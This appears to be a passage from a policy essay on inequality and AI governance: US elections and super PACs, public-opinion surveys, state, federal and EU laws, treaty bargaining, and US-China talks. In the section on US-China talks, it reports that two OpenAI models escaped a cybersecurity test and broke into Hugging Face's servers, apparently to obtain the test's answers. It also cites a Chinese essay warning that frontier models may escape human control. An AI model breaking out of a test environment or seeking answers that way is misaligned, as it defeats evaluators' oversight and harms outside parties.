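Voters cited electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*) and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Black environmental organisers had campaigned against pollution for years. These concerns had little to do with jobs, and people might raise them about any large industrial plant. The most effective opposition to AI has therefore come from people who live near data centers, often in small towns, while the people whose work AI can do are mostly in city offices. None of the measures regulates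 AI models, so Masley's worry that bans on data centers will replace safety rules still applies.

Democrats won control of Congress on the same day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes this partly to anger over data centres. It is hard to tell how much that anger contributed, because the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm and because Democrats also gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures, spread far more widely than the disputes over data centres.

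Two networks of super PACs with money from the AI industry took part in the campaign. OpenAI's president and investors back Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Public First started a few months later to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. Its donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in a New York City district, Alex Bores. Bores had sponsored New York's AI safety law in the state legislature.

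As the public grew angrier, the networks became more cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their largest general-election bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Republicans lost ground across the country that year, so these defeats cannot show that AI money drove voters away, only that it was not enough to elect most of the candidates it supported.

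The industry could still gain influence if legislators believe its money decides elections. Cryptocurrency companies built such a reputation through their main super PAC, Fairshake, which spreads small sums over races that its candidates are almost certain to win (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). In 2026 its side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress comes largely from legislators' fear of this record, and that the 2026 results have weakened that leverage. AI companies copied the method with a smaller budget (about $80 million of the two industries' $250 million), which now looks less frightening too.

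### Whom people want to make the rules

Rules for AI need public acceptance as well as legislative votes. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features were combined at random, if people chose proposals with a particular feature more often, that feature must have attracted them.

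People chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. They also preferred governments to firms, by only about 3 points. For AI at work, where mass displacement would occur, they had no clear preference between the two.

Neither trust in government nor position on the left-right scale predicted whether people wanted AI regulated. Trust did predict who they wanted to regulate it, with people who trusted their government more leaning more strongly towards government rules. A distrustful public may therefore demand rules as strongly as a trusting one but be less willing to accept the body that writes them.

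Preferences also varied with social position. Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government over firms was 8.6 points stronger. If legislatures follow the wishes of affluent citizens, they will tend to write government rules that put somewhat less weight on safety than most people want.

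The table shows each country's answers and the World Inequality Lab's estimate of the share of income that went to its richest tenth of people in 2021. Lundgren and Tallberg measured support for regulation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Income share of richest tenth | Support for regulating AI | Preferred rule-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 66% | 5.07 | No clear preference |
| Brazil | 59% | 5.28 | Firms, slightly |
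| India | 57% | 4.77 | No clear preference |
| United States | 45% | 5.40 | Government |
| China | 42% | 5.59 | Government |
| Germany | 37% | 5.30 | Government |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 5.54 | Government |

The three most unequal countries are also the three whose people do not prefer government rules, and their support for regulation is the lowest. If preferences had nothing to do with inequality, a match this exact would occur by chance only one time in 35. This seems to support the inequality view, but the comparison covers only seven countries, and the result for India depends on how the survey is weighted. When Lundgren and Tallberg dropped the weights that correct for the underrepresentation of less educated people in the sample, Indians did prefer government rules.

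Another explanation fits the table about as well. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to firms where the state is less able to regulate complicated technology. South Africa, Brazil and India are all poorer than the United States, Germany and Britain, and they probably have less money for specialist regulators. We cannot separate this institutional view from the inequality view with only seven countries. China is the most useful case because its average income is close to Brazil's, but it has both lower inequality and a stronger state, so the two views make the same prediction about how it differs from Brazil.

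Polls that measure trust directly show a different pattern. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 89 percent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent of Americans and 22 percent of Greeks, although incomes are far more equal in Greece than in India. Indians may trust their government and technology firms equally, which would also explain their answer in the table.

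Trust in the state does not necessarily carry over to AI either. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compared Denmark, where 67 percent of people tend to trust their parliament, with Romania, where 25 percent do. Romanians trusted AI slightly more than Danes did (4.1 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied with the safeguards around it (4.2 against 3.7). These figures come from online panels of about 1,000 people in each country, and 56 percent of the Romanian panel had a degree, so the results may overstate how content ordinary Romanians are with AI.

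### Laws passed, stalled and postponed

State governments have passed most of the AI legislation in the United States. McGuire reports that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from disclosure to safety tests. Three large states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Illinois goes furthest, with a law that will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

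Congress has passed nothing comparable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and has one Republican backer.

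The European Union started regulating AI earlier but has since slowed down. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, regulates "high-risk" systems such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The rules for most of these systems were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. An amendment moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The amendment also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images, starting in December 2026.

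The political response to AI has been quick compared with the response to the China trade shock, when tariffs took 17 years to arrive. California passed its AI law less than three years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But AI is also changing much faster than import competition did, so even a law passed this quickly may come late.

Enforcement remains largely untested. A first violation in New York can bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. That is small enough for a developer to pay willingly if failing to report protects a valuable product, so the law will depend heavily on publicity and the threat of larger penalties.

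### Inequality, division, lobbying or speed

New York, California and Illinois, which were among the first American states to legislate on AI, are all more unequal than most. New York has the highest income Gini of any state, and California has one of the highest. The European Union, where incomes are more equal than in the United States, has postponed its rules. These comparisons prove little about cause, because California and New York are also rich, and California is home to most of the leading developers. But they count against the simple view that inequality makes governments slow to legislate.

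Division between the parties explains the American record better. California, New York and Illinois all have Democratic governors and legislatures, so one party could pass a law without the other's consent. This matches Alesina and colleagues' finding that governments act sooner in a crisis when one party holds power. In Washington, Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029. The obstacle is disagreement among politicians about who should regulate AI and how strictly. Among the public, Republicans and Democrats worry about AI's dangers almost equally.

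Federalism reduces that obstacle but also adds to the delay. States can act while Congress is deadlocked, and a developer that operates in every state has to follow the strictest state's rules. But in March 2026 the White House published a framework that focused on overriding state rules, whereas the three bills in Congress would leave those rules in place. Supporters of state laws may see little reason to accept a weak federal law, and the industry may hope that a friendlier Congress will remove the state rules. This is close to Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition, except that each new state law makes waiting more expensive for the companies, so the industry may be the first to accept a compromise.

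Lobbying is harder to assess, partly because it can keep bills from being introduced at all. The industry's wealth did not stop New York from passing the law Bores sponsored, and it won few competitive races in 2026. It could still have shaped the details of legislation. The FRONTIER Act's lack of binding standards, for example, might reflect lobbying, a search for Republican votes or sincere doubt about what the standards should be. Inequality may do more harm through political spending than through public anger, since the founders and investors funding the super PACs are among the richest people in the country. Their money has gone to both sides, however, because Public First's donors favour tighter rules.

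Neither inequality nor party division explains the European delay well. The rules for high-risk systems depend on technical standards that spell out, for example, how a company should test a hiring tool for bias. The bodies that write those standards missed their deadlines, so companies would have had to obey the law without knowing exactly what it required. Business groups lobbied hard for the postponement, but the problem was real, and a more equal Europe would have faced it too. More people who can write and check technical standards would have reduced the delay, and governments can hire them before the next law takes effect.

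## Inequality and international agreement on advanced AI

A state can make its own developers, but not foreign ones, test their systems, so its capacity to govern AI includes the ability to agree on rules with other states. Inequality could weaken that ability. A wide gap between households could prevent a government from winning domestic approval for an international deal. A wide gap between countries could leave most of them with no say in the deal and little reason to keep to it.

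### Bargaining abroad and at home

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Robert Putnam (1988) describes an international negotiation as a two-level game. A leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with legislators, agencies and interest groups at another, and a deal has to satisfy both. Putnam calls approval at home "ratification", whether or not it involves a vote. Japan's military, for example, had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty in 1930, so the theory also covers states without free elections. A country's "win-set" is all the deals that would win approval at home, and two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

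Suppose two countries are negotiating how many times a year foreign inspectors may visit each country's AI data centres. Country A distrusts its rival and wants many visits. Country B wants to protect its secrets and would accept at most 50. In country A's senate, 55 of the 100 members would accept a treaty with at least 20 visits, another 20 insist on at least 40, and the remaining 25 insist on at least 60.

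| Approval needed in country A | Fewest visits A can ratify | Most visits B can ratify | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 20 | 50 | 20 to 50 |
| Two thirds | 40 | 50 | 40 to 50 |
| Two thirds, after ten senators harden | 60 | 50 | None |

If a simple majority were enough, A's negotiator might have to settle for 20 visits. The two-thirds rule raises the minimum to 40, so the sceptical senators get country A a better deal. Then a nationalist party campaigns against the treaty, and ten of the senators who wanted 40 visits start demanding 60. Only 65 senators would now accept 40 visits, two short of the two-thirds needed, and the talks fail.

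American negotiators used their sceptics in this way over the Panama Canal in the 1970s. The Secretary of State warned Panama several times that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. In 1978 the Senate approved it by 68 votes to 32.

A deal can be easier to reach when people in a country disagree about what a treaty should do than when they all want the same thing and disagree only about how long to hold out for it. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, which could be, for instance, a cap on the largest AI systems and a treaty that only requires testing. If 45 percent of voters would accept only the cap, 45 percent only the testing treaty and 10 percent either, each treaty can win 55 percent of the vote, so the country can sign either. If 90 percent would accept only the cap and 10 percent either, the testing treaty wins just 10 percent, so the country can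 sign only the cap.

Inequality could produce both kinds of disagreement. Workers who fear for their jobs might want a cap while shareholders want only testing, which would give a negotiator more room to reach a deal. But people who have lost income or standing might also come to distrust the rival country, as many Americans did after the China trade shock. That would leave the negotiator less room. So theory alone cannot show whether inequality makes a treaty more or less likely.

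Putnam's account does suggest one way wealth inequality could do harm. People who lose little if talks fail will demand more before they approve a deal. For example, he expects two-earner families to be more willing to strike than one-earner families. In negotiations over AI, a household with shares in AI companies might even profit if talks failed, while a household that lives on wages has no such protection. If legislators listen mainly to affluent people, the win-set could be small even when most voters want a deal.

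A leader can sometimes use foreign pressure to overcome opponents at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra public spending and tax cuts equal to 1 percent of its national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. In each government a minority already wanted the policy, and Putnam thinks that minority would have lost without the summit. American officials who want stricter rules for AI could likewise present them as necessary in exchange for Chinese restraint, which the United States cannot secure through domestic law alone.

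Putnam's basic model assumes a negotiator with no aims of his own who wants a deal his constituents will accept. But a president who gains votes by confronting a rival may prefer no deal. Milne (2011) also challenges the theory in *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations*, using archives from the talks on ending the Vietnam War.

### Populist governments and international bodies

The most obvious way discontent at home can cause international agreements to fail is through populist governments. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation the United States belonged to (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2025, *Exit from International Organizations*). In January 2026 he ordered the country to withdraw from 66 international bodies.

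Most withdrawals have had other causes, however. In an earlier study of 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014, the same two political scientists found that geopolitics was the main driver. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026), they say withdrawal is often a last attempt to renegotiate after a government has failed to change an organisation from within. On this view, threatening to leave is often a bargaining move, much like pointing to a hostile senate.

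*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* examines how withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 affected the organisations themselves. It uses hazard models to estimate the chance that an organisation that has survived so far will soon die, and how a withdrawal changes that chance. Losing several members raised the risk, but losing one could make no difference. When a region's dominant power left, the shock could lead to reform, and countries sometimes came back. An AI agreement might be more fragile than these organisations, because the United States and China lead the field and losing either would remove much of what the agreement was meant to govern.

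Populists can also damage international agreements without leaving them. *Beyond Exit* compares Hungary under Viktor Orbán with the first Trump administration and distinguishes four ways of disengaging: criticism, obstruction, extortion and exit. Both governments switched between them as it suited them. Carnegie, Clark and Zucker (2024) argue that populists can weaken compliance by interfering with the information that international bodies collect. This would be a serious problem for an AI treaty that required members to report every very large system they train. A government that trains five and reports two may do more harm than one that openly leaves, because the other members will still believe that it complies.

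Funding follows a similar pattern. According to The Loop's *Trump and the unmaking of multilateralism*, populist governments tend to cut aid given through international bodies while keeping or expanding aid given directly to other countries. The article attributes this to a wish for control rather than for withdrawal, and notes that the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, spoke increasingly of partnership once in office. A UN fund for AI in poorer countries might therefore struggle to raise money from governments that would happily offer such help directly.

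Populists do not oppose every kind of cooperation. *Why populism may facilitate non-state actors’ access to international environmental institutions* uses data on the design of environmental agreements since the 1970s. The results suggest that populist governments favour giving non-state groups formal access to these agreements, probably to weaken established elites and bring in their own supporters.

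All of this evidence concerns populism, so it bears on inequality only if inequality makes populists more likely to govern. Even then, inequality could have a much smaller effect than populism. Suppose, hypothetically, that wide income gaps raise the chance of a populist government from 20 to 30 percent, and that a populist government has a 40 percent chance of abandoning an AI treaty, compared with 20 percent for any other government. Populism then doubles the risk, but wide income gaps raise the overall chance that the country abandons the treaty only from 24 to 26 percent. The real figures could be larger or smaller, and the link between prior inequality and populist victories is uncertain.

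### Countries without leading models

A country with very equal incomes may still have no influence over AI if it has no leading models and few chips. A few rich countries have 87 percent of large AI models, 86 percent of AI start-ups and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital, according to World Bank figures cited by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the problems of governing AI globally. China describes itself as a developing country, so it probably accounts for much of the remaining 13 percent of models, which would leave very little for all other countries.

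The essay appeared in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, which has an interest in presenting China as the champion of poorer states, but its description of those states' position is plausible. Many lack the data centres, and the data in their own languages, to build large models, so they have little say in what negotiators discuss, are absent when experts write standards, and have to adapt to rules others make.

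Poorer states have the most weight in the UN General Assembly, where every country has one vote. In July 2024, more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution that called for help in building AI capacity. In August 2025, the Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Every government can speak at the dialogue about closing the gap in AI capacity, but the dialogue cannot make binding decisions and does not cover military AI.

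Poorer countries matter to an agreement even if they never build a leading model, because developers could move work to their data centres. The United States is already worried about this, and in November 2026 it tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

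Suppose a country can earn $50 million a year by hosting developers who want to avoid safety tests. If the members of a treaty offer it computing power worth $30 million a year to join and enforce the tests, it will do better by staying out. If they also stop selling chips to outsiders, and this costs the country $40 million a year, it will earn only $10 million outside the treaty and will do better by joining. The chip ban would not be enough without the offer, because the country would still earn $10 million a year by staying out and nothing by joining.

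The best-known bargain of this kind is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. China's current offers on AI are less demanding. *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Qiushi 求是网, 2026), a follow-up to Qing Yuan's essay, proposes giving developing countries computing power, training and simple applications. It attaches no safety conditions and opposes imposing a single regulatory model. China also set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026. That July it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

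How AI is shared affects whether it can be used to reward compliance with an agreement. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI. Once a country has downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back, so the offer cannot reward continued compliance. A developer can withdraw access to a model that runs on its own computers, so this access can be conditional on compliance, but it makes the recipient dependent on the developer. Poorer countries have good reason to doubt that promised access would last, because a 2026 American government order cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two best models.

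Sharing also conflicts with one of the aims of safety rules, because more computing power and better models in more places would give criminals and careless developers more opportunities. A fund could reduce the conflict by paying for clinics, schools and local-language tools that run on modest systems, but governments that want their own AI industry may not consider that a fair exchange.

### Talks between the United States and China

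The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. China confirmed five days after the summit that the leaders had agreed to an official dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The dialogue's first session took place in September, just before Xi visited Washington.

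At the Washington summit, the United States and China agreed to continue their dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) points out that it is still unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a foreign company's servers, the lack of an agreed definition could let officials in Washington treat the incident as a private matter, and Beijing would learn of it from the news.

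In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the test's answers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan 钟言, 2026), a commentary on the *Qiushi* website about who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, treated the incident as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. It also criticised the EU for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation.

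Qing Yuan's November essay went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It said AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion (a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in its abilities), and that this could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026).

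The warning does not commit China to anything. The same essay accuses certain countries of using export controls to split the AI industry and of forming exclusive clubs outside the UN. The follow-up article proposes that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects could build trust, but none would reduce the danger of losing control of an AI system.

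The American position is just as mixed. On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said that the United States opposed regulation that would stifle AI and "won't allow that to happen" (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). Xi called for keeping AI under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Yet Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

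A leader whose supporters dislike global rules can more easily approve a hotline or a statement of principle than a treaty with inspectors. In Putnam's terms, the military promise falls inside almost anyone's win-set, since few voters or generals want a machine to start a war, but the promise is also very hard to verify. The chip trade is more contentious. The latest American restrictions came in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent had publicly disagreed with the Commerce Secretary about how far such limits should go. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington as tests of the truce. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

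### Whether only a few governments and firms matter

Two presidents and a few officials have conducted the talks between China and the United States, and a small number of companies would have to carry out most of any agreement. Household inequality seems to have had little influence on the talks. The richest tenth of people receive a similar share of income in both countries, and the disputes are mostly about chips, trade and military advantage. Other countries may have to live with the result, however equally their own incomes are distributed. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, describes the fear that the two countries could strike a bargain that affects others without consulting them.

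The agreement to protect the ozone layer is a good test of this view, because a few governments and firms dominated those negotiations too. A small number of chemical companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The largest, the American firm DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut production and use of CFCs. The US Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, although American incomes had grown markedly more unequal over the previous decade. Ten days later DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

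So household inequality did not visibly get in the way, but inequality between countries did. China and India, which expected to need hundreds of millions of refrigerators, refused to join a treaty that would make them pay for a problem rich countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it. China joined in 1991, India joined in 1992, and eventually every member of the UN joined.

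CFCs were an easy case, however, because few voters stood to lose a job or a fortune, and DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Limits on greenhouse gases threatened far more people's incomes. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against signing any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or bind rich countries without also binding developing ones. The kind of special treatment that had brought China and India into the ozone agreement made a climate agreement unacceptable to the Senate.

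A treaty that slowed the development of AI would threaten some of the most valuable companies in the world, and many Americans own shares in those companies through pension funds. Voters would also have to fund benefits for foreigners while some feared losing their own jobs. In both respects the treaty would resemble the climate treaty more than the ozone treaty. Voters who think their own government has neglected them may be the least willing to pay, though neither case shows whether unequal countries have more of these voters.

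A president can avoid the Senate by making an agreement on his own authority, as Trump has done with Xi, but his successor can cancel it just as easily. Barack Obama did not submit the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to the Senate as a treaty, and Trump abandoned it in 2018. The understandings on AI face the same risk after the 2028 presidential election, and by then American voters may have begun to lose jobs to AI in large numbers.
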